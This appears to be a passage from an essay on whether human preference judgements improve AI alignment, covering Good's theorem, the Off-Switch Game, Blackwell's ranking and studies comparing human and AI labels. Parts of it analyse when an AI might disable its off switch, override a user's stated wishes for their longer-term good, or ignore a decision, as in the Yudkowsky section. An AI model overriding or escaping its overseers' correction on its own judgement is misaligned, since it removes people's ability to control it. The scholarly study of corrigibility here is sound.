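If preferences aren't the final standard, a developer may want to correct them. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such a correction correspond to anything real, whether the correction might discard valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. They don't argue these points at length, but the worry about abuse is hard to dismiss, because a company that can reclassify complaints as bias never has to act on them.

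A correction is easier to justify when the person being corrected already accepts the principle behind it. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann and colleagues discuss transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People often break this rule even though they fully agree with it. The paper attributes this to people losing track of the options and warns that an AI trained on such choices would copy the confusion. It describes a method that asks people to compare A with B, then B with C, and infers "A over C" without asking.

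This enforces the person's own principle, but it can still lose information. Seeing A next to C might have helped her notice a mistake in A that she had missed. She would then have had a good reason to choose C and revise her earlier answers, but the method gives her no chance to do so.

Corrections that the person rejects are harder to defend. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses AI designed to support human flourishing. It raises but does not answer the questions of when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is.

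Knowing someone's values doesn't settle when to override them either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports experiments in which participants sometimes preferred an AI adviser that reasoned from their values, even when it didn't recommend the option those values favoured. Even when an adviser matched their values in both its reasons and its recommendation, participants didn't always trust it with tasks in which it would have more autonomy. The paper concludes that agreeing with a person's measured values doesn't give an AI permission to act.

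Declared preferences have a role here that evidence about a person's welfare can't fill. If the man with the dessert habit tells his assistant to stop planning his meals, it should stop, even if its plans would be good for him. He has authority over his own dinners without representing anyone else. A rater who judges a stranger's conversation has no such authority, and a user's authority is weaker when her choice affects other people, as with the copyrighted stories. The defence against overriding people therefore protects users' preferences about their own affairs more strongly than it protects the verdicts of paid raters.

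### Volition and the quick choice

A helper sometimes has good reason to depart from a person's literal request. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. A friend knows that it is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

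Yudkowsky extends the idea to humanity, proposing its coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He intended this as a starting point that could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a different procedure, and said he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

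Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person's actual decision and an extrapolation of it by how hard the extrapolation would be to explain to them. Fred would accept the correction about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. Suppose he also decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Fred would be horrified by the plan if he outgrew his hatred, but it might take a lot of argument to convince him of this today. At a long distance, his present self couldn't understand the extrapolated wish at all.

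Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend, Fred, should go no further than Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are poor at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to a superintelligent AI. He thinks such a system wouldn't help Fred by warning him about a disastrous wish and then granting it.

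A rater's click records her actual decision, without extrapolating to what she would choose if she knew more. Suppose that answer A, the plain explanation of mortgages, gives a wrong interest rate and the rater picks it without checking. She would have picked B if she had known about the error, so her click on A is like Fred's request for box A.

Often, though, a quick choice will match the one she would make after checking the facts, so it carries some information about her volition. Suppose the developer initially thinks her informed choice is equally likely to be A or B. If quick and informed choices match 80% of the time, a quick choice provides about 0.28 of the 1 bit the developer is missing. If they match 60% of the time, it provides only 0.03, and at 50% it provides nothing.

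A developer could estimate this percentage by giving some raters the facts and more time, and counting how many change their minds. Treating the slower choice as the better guide is a normative assumption, though a widely shared one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation.

The test works only when the better-informed rater would be much like the actual one. Nobody can put a rater through years of moral growth and then ask which answer she prefers. Some changes in values also involve more than becoming better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people may take up an art in order to appreciate it better, or adopt a new way of life. If someone's values change in this way, her later preferences aren't simply what her earlier self would have wanted with more facts.

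Helping raters to reflect can also change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, and partly form them while interacting with a system. This makes it unclear which preferences should count. An AI assistant that briefs raters before they choose may inform them or merely persuade them, and their choices could look the same in both cases.

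Knowing why a rater chose as she did would help with short-distance corrections. Conitzer and colleagues describe a design in which raters justify their rankings by saying how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed menu. A rater who picks A and gives accuracy as her reason has told the developer what she was looking for, much as Fred's friend knows that he wants the diamond. When the developer discovers that A gives the wrong interest rate, it can infer that she would now choose B. With only her click on A, it would have to guess whether she cared about the interest rate.

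## When is more preference data guaranteed to help?

The best argument for the strong form of the claim, that adding human judgements never makes a system worse, is that a developer can discard any judgement that turns out to be useless. Knowing that a rater picked answer A therefore seems harmless, even if the developer can't tell why she picked it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this claim in 1967. He showed that someone who can look at evidence before making a decision, without giving anything up to do so, should never expect to do worse by looking.

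The idea predates the proof. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of rational choice in the 1950s, explained that the theorem holds because a person is "free to ignore the observation".

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose an act a without knowing the state of the world s, and the result is worth U(a, s). If it chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected value:

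V(now) = max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a, s)

It could instead look at a signal first. After seeing result k, it updates its probabilities and takes the act that is now best. Before looking, it expects this to be worth:

V(look) = Σ_k P(k) max_a Σ_s P(s | k) U(a, s)

Let a* be the act it would choose without looking. After any result, a* is still available, so the best act is at least as good as a*. Choosing the best act after each result is therefore at least as good on average as always choosing a*, which is worth V(now). This means V(look) ≥ V(now), and the two are equal only if the same act is best after every result.

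In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't lower the total, because the government could still choose the same regime everywhere.

The theorem is about what the agent should expect, so individual outcomes can still be bad. A tip from a usually reliable source can be wrong, and a system trained on good judgements can turn out worse than one trained without them. The strong form therefore has to mean that adding judgements never makes a system worse in expectation.

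### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that serves a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can disable its off switch and act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

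If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. By waiting, the robot gets the larger of U and 0 in every case. Without asking, it has to choose one option for all cases. The larger of U and 0 is never below either of them, so its average can't be below the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

An assistant might have to decide whether to delete a user's folder. Deleting it is worth +10 if the user is finished with it and −20 if she still wants it. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she is finished with it.

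- Deleting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.
- Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the assistant deletes the folder only when it should.

The gain of 6 depends on the assistant's uncertainty. If it already knew what she wanted, her answer could add nothing, and even a small chance of her answering wrongly would be a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot has a reason to accept correction when it is uncertain about what people want and believes they choose well.

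### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because she mixes up her folders. If the assistant always obeys, it deletes an unwanted folder with probability 0.6(1 − e) and a wanted one with probability 0.4e. Obeying is worth:

10 × 0.6(1 − e) − 20 × 0.4e = 6 − 14e

This is negative once e is above 3/7, or about 43%. An assistant that knows e can do better. It can obey her, ignore her, or do the opposite of what she says:

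| User's error rate | Always obeys | Knows the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 45% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 90% | −6.6 | 4.6 |
| 100% | −8 | 6 |

At a 50% error rate, her answer gives no information. An assistant that knows this leaves the folder alone and loses nothing by having asked, but one that trusts her loses 1 on average. At a 45% error rate, she is right more often than not, but obeying her is still worse than never asking, because a wrong deletion loses twice as much as a right one gains.

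An assistant can learn as much from a user who is always wrong as from one who is always right, provided it knows which kind of user it has. Good's theorem doesn't supply that knowledge. Like the dessert eater's assistant, it needs a normative assumption about how the user's answers relate to what she wants before the theorem applies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger β means more noise. This is the Bradley–Terry model for a choice between the action and doing nothing. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is better than its best alternative by:

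Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the chance that she allows the action, π′(U) is how fast this chance rises with U, and a correction is any case where she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains from waiting if it is very uncertain and her decision depends closely on U, but loses if it is already fairly sure and she often overrules it for no good reason.

Their example of a loss is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it shouldn't offer him a big red off switch. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that waits in the Off-Switch Game must follow the human's answer, whereas Good's agent can ignore the answer it gets.

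In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Making the robot as uncertain as possible therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof is valid, so any exception must violate one of its assumptions. One assumption is that the agent has a definite opinion about how reliable the source is. In an example from Ahmed and Salow, a gambler hears a tip about a horse. The tip may be poor, but for the proof to apply, he must have some view of how likely the horse is to win given each possible forecast.

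Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* shows what can happen without one. His example uses a coin and a football result, but the same numbers work for a rater judging an answer. Suppose she is equally likely to call the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The agent knows only that, whichever she says, she is right with the same probability r, which is between 10% and 90%. Before she speaks, the chance that the answer is correct is r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is 50% for any r. After she speaks, it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

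Suppose the agent holds a bet that wins €1 if the answer is correct and loses €1 otherwise. Before she speaks, the bet is worth €0. Afterwards, it is worth −€0.80 in the worst case, so an agent that judges bets by their worst case would pay €0.50 to get out of it. The agent would do this no matter what she said, so it would prefer not to hear her.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) finds that Good's theorem fails for imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision theories, not only under the worst-case rule. It favours theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require the agent to avoid it.

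The guarantee also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. If she sees the first toss and reasons well, she can make a modest bet worth 1/3 of a dollar. But she thinks that with probability ε she will read too much into one toss and make a reckless bet worth −$2. Looking is therefore worth (1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. Not betting is worth 0, so she should then refuse to look, even if she would have reasoned perfectly. Neth explains blind grading the same way, because a teacher who knows whose essay she is reading may give too much weight to the student's last mark.

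The guarantee requires that observing something does not change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He checks that it is dry by lighting it, so it is useless when he needs it.

The guarantee also requires that the agent's choice not be evidence about the state, at least if the agent judges acts by what they indicate. In Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. Skyrms supposes that the predictor offers you a look inside first and says her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. You might expect to take both boxes whatever you saw. Looking would then be evidence that the closed box is empty, so you would decline if you judged acts by what they indicate.

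The guarantee also requires that other people not respond to what the agent knows. Wheeler discusses a game by Martin Osborne that one can picture as a sale. The buyer can trust the seller or play safe. If he trusts her, he gets 2 if she is honest and 0 if she tries to cheat. If he plays safe, he always gets 1. The seller gets 2 for dealing honestly with a trusting buyer. She also has two ways to cheat him, only one of which will work. She gets 3 if she chooses the one that works and 0 if she chooses the other.

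If she doesn't know which one works, cheating is worth 1.5 on average, so she deals honestly, he trusts her, and both get 2. If he knows that she has found out, he expects her to cheat and plays safe, so she gets at most 1.5. She could promise to ignore what she knows, but he would have no reason to believe her.

Ahmed and Salow add two controversial cases. In one, an unmarked clock has a hand that points to one of 60 positions, and you can tell its position from a glance only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. So you will think the number is probably even whenever it is odd, and probably odd whenever it is even. If you could pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even that returns $1 if it wins, you would always buy the losing bet after looking. You could avoid this if you knew exactly which three positions your glance had left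 open, because the middle one would be right. The example therefore depends on the disputed view that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

The other case concerns people who dislike risk in ways that violate expected utility theory. They care about the whole spread of a gamble's outcomes. If they make the best choice after each possible signal, they can end up with an overall gamble they would have rejected at the start.

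### More informative data can be worse

Good's theorem compares observing data with not observing it. To compare two sources of data, or "experiments", statisticians use a ranking that David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) gives two equivalent definitions: one experiment is more informative than another if every decision maker would consider it at least as good, or if adding noise to it can produce the other.

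For example, if a rater is wrong 10% of the time and someone reverses 12.5% of her verdicts at random, the results are wrong 20% of the time. A rater with a 10% error rate is therefore at least as useful as one with a 20% error rate, whatever the decision. Throwing away part of a dataset also counts as adding noise, so by Blackwell's ranking, a set of preference data is always at least as informative as any part of it. This seems to support the strong form.

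The guarantee depends on the decision maker using the right model. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, AISTATS, 2026) shows that the standard way of comparing experiments fails when the model is misspecified. The designs it ranks as most informative can then do harm by amplifying bias and producing confident but wrong conclusions.

In the folder example, suppose the user has a 30% error rate and the assistant knows this. If she says "delete", the chance that the folder is unwanted rises from 60% to 78%. Obeying her is worth 1.8 on average. Now give the assistant a bolder option, deleting the folder and all its backups, worth +20 if she is finished with it and −100 if she isn't. This option has positive expected value only if the chance that she is finished with the folder is above 83%, so the assistant is right to leave the backups alone after one "delete".

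Next, the assistant asks two of her colleagues, who repeat what she said. If it treats all three answers as independent, three "deletes" raise its estimate to 95%, and it deletes the backups too. The true chance is still 78%. Its policy is now worth 0.42 × 20 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.6, compared with 1.8 when it asked only her. The assistant did worse because it had the wrong model of how the colleagues arrived at their answers, even though its record of what they said was accurate.

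Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, find that two other mistakes, wrong beliefs about the world and misperceived signals, can each change the ranking of experiments and possibly reverse it. Underreacting to evidence, as well as overreacting, can also violate the ranking, according to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), because an agent that underreacts may fail to use the additional information.

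This makes it harder to decide what data to collect. A common method picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is calculated from the assumed model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that if the model is wrong, the method may favour experiments that look informative but aren't. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) describes an alternative that measures the information gained or lost relative to the true model. Callahan and Catanach prove that this measure satisfies new axioms they propose for misspecified models, although it violates the old ones.

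### When a fixed rule uses the data

People who collect data often can't choose how it is used. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies cases in which a fixed rule turns the data into an action. A drug company, for instance, has to design a trial knowing which statistical test the regulator will apply. The paper splits the expected loss into the loss that would remain under the best possible use of the data and the extra loss from using the fixed rule instead. More informative data can't increase the first part, but it can increase the second by more than it reduces the first.

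They also prove that, for rules that depend only on the probabilities after seeing the data, more informative data is guaranteed not to hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that the curve of expected loss plotted against the probabilities never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points.

In the original folder example, without the backups, deletion is worthwhile only when the chance that the folder is unwanted is above two-thirds. Suppose the assistant instead deletes whenever the chance is above 60%. Before asking, the chance is exactly 60%, so it does nothing and loses nothing. A "delete" from a user with a 45% error rate raises the chance to 65%. The assistant then deletes when it should not, and asking loses 0.3 on average. With a 20% error rate, asking gains 3.2 on average under the same rule. The curve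 fails the test because the expected loss jumps from 0 to 2 just above 60%, and the weak evidence moves the chance into the range between 60% and two-thirds, where the rule is wrong.

One of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulations shows how much the rule can matter. A manufacturer inspects a batch of goods to convince a sceptical consumer to accept it. When the manufacturer stopped as soon as it had settled its own doubts, the average loss was 0.65, worse than the 0.52 from inspecting at random until the budget ran out. When it chose inspections based on how the consumer would react, the average loss was 0.27.

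### What ordinary RLHF satisfies

A training pipeline is also a fixed rule for turning data into behaviour, although Iqbal and Rainforth don't discuss RLHF. The usual pipeline meets some of the theorem's conditions but violates the most important ones.

The guarantee requires that observing something doesn't change it. This mostly holds for stored pairs of answers, because reading a finished answer doesn't alter it. It is less likely to hold when the system is learning about a user whose preferences shift as they talk. Paid raters with no stake in the result may have little reason to respond strategically, but users and interest groups might do so.

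Developers rarely know how reliable raters are. If InstructGPT's contractors made mistakes independently and at the same rate, their 72.6% agreement would fit an error rate of about 16% or about 84% equally well. If they shared mistakes, other rates would also be possible.

It is also doubtful that the scores are updated correctly, because the Bradley–Terry formula only approximates how people judge. Adding comparisons reduces random error in the scores but doesn't remove any error that comes from the formula.

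The biggest difference from Good's agent is that the pipeline can't ignore the data. No step in training tests whether the finished system would be better without some of the pairs, and training favours answers with high predicted scores however uncertain those predictions are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if its average estimate were certain. The penalty that keeps the system near its starting point limits the damage from bad judgements and the benefit from good ones in the same way.

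A developer can restore some of this freedom by training one system with the new judgements and one without, then keeping the better one. If the developer can correctly tell which is better, then apart from the cost, adding the judgements can't leave it with a worse system. Hidden tests might be an adequate measure for code. For an explanation of mortgages, the developer would need something like experts with time to check the facts, or evidence of how buyers fared after reading it. Testing with more raters from the same pool would not be enough, because any mistake the raters shared would make the system trained on their judgements look better.

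Without an independent measure, the developer has to rely on raters being right often enough for the pipeline it uses. In the original folder example, an assistant that always obeys needs a user who is right more than 4/7 of the time. If the loss from a wrong deletion were 100 instead of 20, she would have to be right more than 87% of the time.

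## What have human judgements added in practice, compared with the alternatives?

Researchers have compared human judgements with hand-written scores, demonstrations and AI judges. Most studies asked more raters to judge which system was better, so their results mainly measure which system raters prefer. A few also checked something raters don't decide, such as the score in a video game.

### Hand-written scores

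Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had an official score, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used only to grade the result. They also stopped episodes from ending early when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the system a hint that falling was bad. This left human feedback as the system's "only guidance about what it ought to do".

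On the robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the official score. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also had a program answer comparisons using that score. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On one task, with a walking robot called Ant, human answers led to better results than the program's. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this seems to have helped more than a hand-written bonus for standing upright did.

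The Atari results varied more. In the racing game Enduro, a system that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the official score gives it little to learn from. Raters gave the system credit for getting closer to overtaking, and when trained on their choices it beat a standard algorithm trained on the score. In Q*bert, the system trained on human comparisons didn't learn to clear even the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

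When raters helped a system learn to overtake in Enduro, they favoured what the official score already rewarded, so their judgements gave better hints about how to reach that aim but no normative information. The researchers then used the same game to train a different aim, driving level with the other cars, and about 1,300 comparisons taught the system to do this much of the time. These judgements did add normative information, because the game's score rewards overtaking and only the comparisons indicated that the system should stay level.

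The 900 comparisons behind the backflip played the same role. The researchers made them themselves, so no rater had to guess what the designers wanted. A formula was also possible. Christiano's team had written a backflip score by hand, and *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared it with learning from preferences and with its own method. With only 350 comparisons, learning from preferences produced a single backflip.

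The timing of the judgements also matters. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, before the system had learned to play. On Pong, this sometimes produced a system that avoided losing points but didn't score them, so the rallies never ended. The early comparisons didn't cover the behaviour that the system developed later. Human error wasn't the cause, because a program had answered the comparisons using the official score.

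### Demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model it started from. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Better prompting could achieve part of this gain. When the researchers put carefully chosen examples before each request to GPT-3, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

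InstructGPT learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, so these figures don't isolate what the comparisons added. A better measure is how often InstructGPT beat a model trained on the demonstrations alone, which was 73% of the time. This is a gap of about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The evaluation was uneven because the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparisons about 33,000. Nobody tested whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have done as well. But the demonstration model had also benefited a little from the comparisons, because the team used the reward model's scores to choose which version of it to keep.

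Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks. The resulting models beat the demonstration model 27% and 30% of the time. The researchers attribute this to public datasets favouring tasks that a program can easily mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

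After the release of ChatGPT, Christiano himself wrote that imitating demonstrations works nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar impact if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He had seen real but modest differences between an OpenAI model tuned on demonstrations and its successor tuned with RLHF.

A critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had behaved far worse than ChatGPT when users provoked it, apparently because Microsoft had not used RLHF. This is weak evidence because the critic was guessing about Microsoft's methods. Even if the guess is wrong, two models can perform about equally on ordinary requests and very differently when people try to make them misbehave, as another commenter noted.

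### AI judges

AI judges are a closer substitute for human raters because they can do the same task. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback, guided by written principles, for harmlessness. The rest of the training worked as in RLHF. Varying the principle from one label to the next produced a more robust reward model than using a single principle.

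Anthropic later tried training a model purely on AI feedback. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful as training went on, according to *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). But that version also left out the helpfulness training that others received. The decline may have come from that omission rather than from the lack of human feedback, so the result doesn't show that only people can judge helpfulness.

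*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained one system on human labels and another on AI labels, and human evaluators compared both with a baseline trained on demonstrations:

| Source of labels | Preferred to baseline, summaries | Preferred to baseline, helpful dialogue | Rated harmless, harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
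| None (baseline) | – | – | 64% |

In head-to-head comparisons, the system trained on AI labels beat the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, a statistical tie. Training on both kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

So human labels had no measurable advantage on these tasks, and on harmlessness they did worse, as judged by other people. This counts against the view that human judgements always add something an AI judge lacks. But the AI judge had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including people's opinions about what is rude, dangerous or well put, so the result doesn't show that it worked without human judgement. A new label from a rater may have repeated what the judge had already learned.

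More recent studies compare human and AI labels directly. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Agreement between people and AI models was similar and in one case reached 90%, while the AI models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. An AI judge can therefore predict a person's choice about as well as another person can. But AI judges may agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case using several of them adds little over using one.

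Human judgement seems to add more when the right answer is debatable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divides pairs into objective ones, whose labels were uncontroversial, and subjective ones, whose labels people might dispute. It then measures how often each way of labelling matched the original human labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
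| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People beat the AI by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. The test somewhat favours people, because success was measured by agreement with human labels. People alone still did worse than people and AI together. The researchers also found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as formatting. Stating in advance what each preference was about helped prevent this.

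### Correcting AI labels with human ones

If AI labels are cheap but biased, a developer can use a small number of human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, work out how to do this during training.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 68% of them. On another 500 pairs, which people have also judged, the AI judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The AI judge therefore picks the longer answer 15 points too often, and the corrected estimate is 68 − 15 = 53%. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human ones would give 67%, because the human labels make up less than 5% of the total.

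The developer could ignore the AI labels and use the human figure of 55%, but with only 500 pairs that figure has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the AI and the people disagree only on the 75 pairs that make up the 15-point gap, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, about the same as 900 human labels would give. If they disagree on 125 pairs, 100 in one direction and 25 in the other, the standard error is about 2.2 points again, and the AI labels add almost no precision.

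Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training loss, which measures how badly the system fits the labels:

corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − (loss on human-checked pairs using AI labels − loss on the same pairs using human labels)

If a different model wrote the answers that people checked, the method gives more weight to answers that the current model would be likely to write. Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained system can fall short of the best possible one. Part of this limit grows with √(ν/n), where n is the number of human-checked pairs and ν is how often human and AI labels disagree. Halving the disagreement rate reduces this part as much as doubling the number of human-checked pairs.

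To test the method, they took preference datasets and reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge. They then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. The table gives each system's win rate, against the untrained starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other two tasks:

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All original labels |
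|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction recovers most of the loss, but random reversals are not much like real bias, because an AI judge that favours long answers makes the same mistake repeatedly. AI models also replaced people in several of the experiments and judged the final comparisons on summaries and dialogue. The results were less clear for a second method, which drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. On summaries, it won 71.7% of the time, while a rival method with no correction won 73.1%.

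Under this method, when a good AI judge is available, human labels matter to the extent that they differ from the AI's, and the developer needs some human labels to measure the difference. But the mathematics can't show that the human labels are right when the two disagree, because it takes them as the standard. One experiment uses a model called Qwen3-30B as the reliable human. Another uses the same model as the biased AI and corrects its labels towards those of a different model. Choosing whose labels are the standard is a normative assumption. If people and the AI judge both overrate long answers by the same amount, the measured bias is zero and the correction leaves the mistake in place.

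### What a higher win rate measures

Whether a system that wins more often has also become better by some other standard is a separate question, and the tests on InstructGPT give a mixed answer:

| Outcome | How the team measured it | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Raters who had supplied training data | Preferred 85% of the time at the largest size |
| Preference | Raters who had not | Preferred about as often |
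| Invented information on tasks such as summarising | Raters marking each answer | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Truthful, informative answers to tricky questions | People checking answers | About twice as many, but slightly worse for the smallest model |
| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | An automatic classifier and people | About 25% less |
| Social bias | Two standard tests | No significant improvement |
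| Reading comprehension and translation | Standard tests | Worse on several, though a change to the training recovered much of the loss |

The new raters came from the same suppliers as the old ones but hadn't taken the screening test. Their agreement shows that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of one team, though both groups could share a taste for, say, confident answers. The results on invented information and truthfulness are better evidence of real improvement, because checking whether a claim is true depends less on taste. But these results compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, so the demonstrations may account for some of the improvement.

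The raters' instructions also differed between training and testing. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. So a rater's judgements can accurately record what she thinks under her instructions and still not capture what the developer wants most.

Models with different values can also have similar win rates. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. Raters chatted with two models at once and made 500 comparisons for each pair. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher, which means raters would choose it about 53% of the time. On helpfulness, the gap was 2 points and not statistically significant.

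The two sets of principles may have led to nearly the same behaviour. But suppose they made no difference in 90% of conversations, and in the other 10% raters preferred the standard model 80% of the time. The standard model's overall win rate would still be only 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%. A developer would have to look at the conversations in which the principles conflict to tell these possibilities apart.

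### What developers do now

Outsiders can't tell how much direct human judgement goes into the newest systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Developers turn to substitutes because human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. The supplier delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones. Many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. Large developers have continued to collect human labels, as Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over a larger share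 of the work.

Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with this rule in the prompt and another without it, then labels the poem that follows the rule as the better answer. This requires no human rater, but the label doesn't show which poem is more enjoyable. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* still treats human annotations as the gold standard for capturing human values.

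Lambert says that the other main use of human data today, besides comparing answers, is writing prompts and difficult tasks, which determine what a model practises. Ordinary users also supply judgements when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models.

Many newer designs combine human judgements with AI judges. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) is about AI agents that must complete a task without leaking sensitive information. For each prompt, two to six annotators compare a pair of answers, mark what each answer leaked or left out, and explain their choice. An AI judge is then given these notes when it scores the system's new answers to that prompt. In an alternative version, the judge learns from all the notes in advance and doesn't see them when scoring.

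Either way, the judge scores each new answer against each of the others on a scale from −2 to +2, and the answer's reward is the average of those scores. An answer that gets +2, +1 and −1 against three others receives about 0.67. The annotators never see these new answers, but the reasons they gave can still affect the scores. For example, a note that an answer revealed a patient's diagnosis helps the judge score other answers far more than a bare preference would.

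### Christiano's defence and its critics

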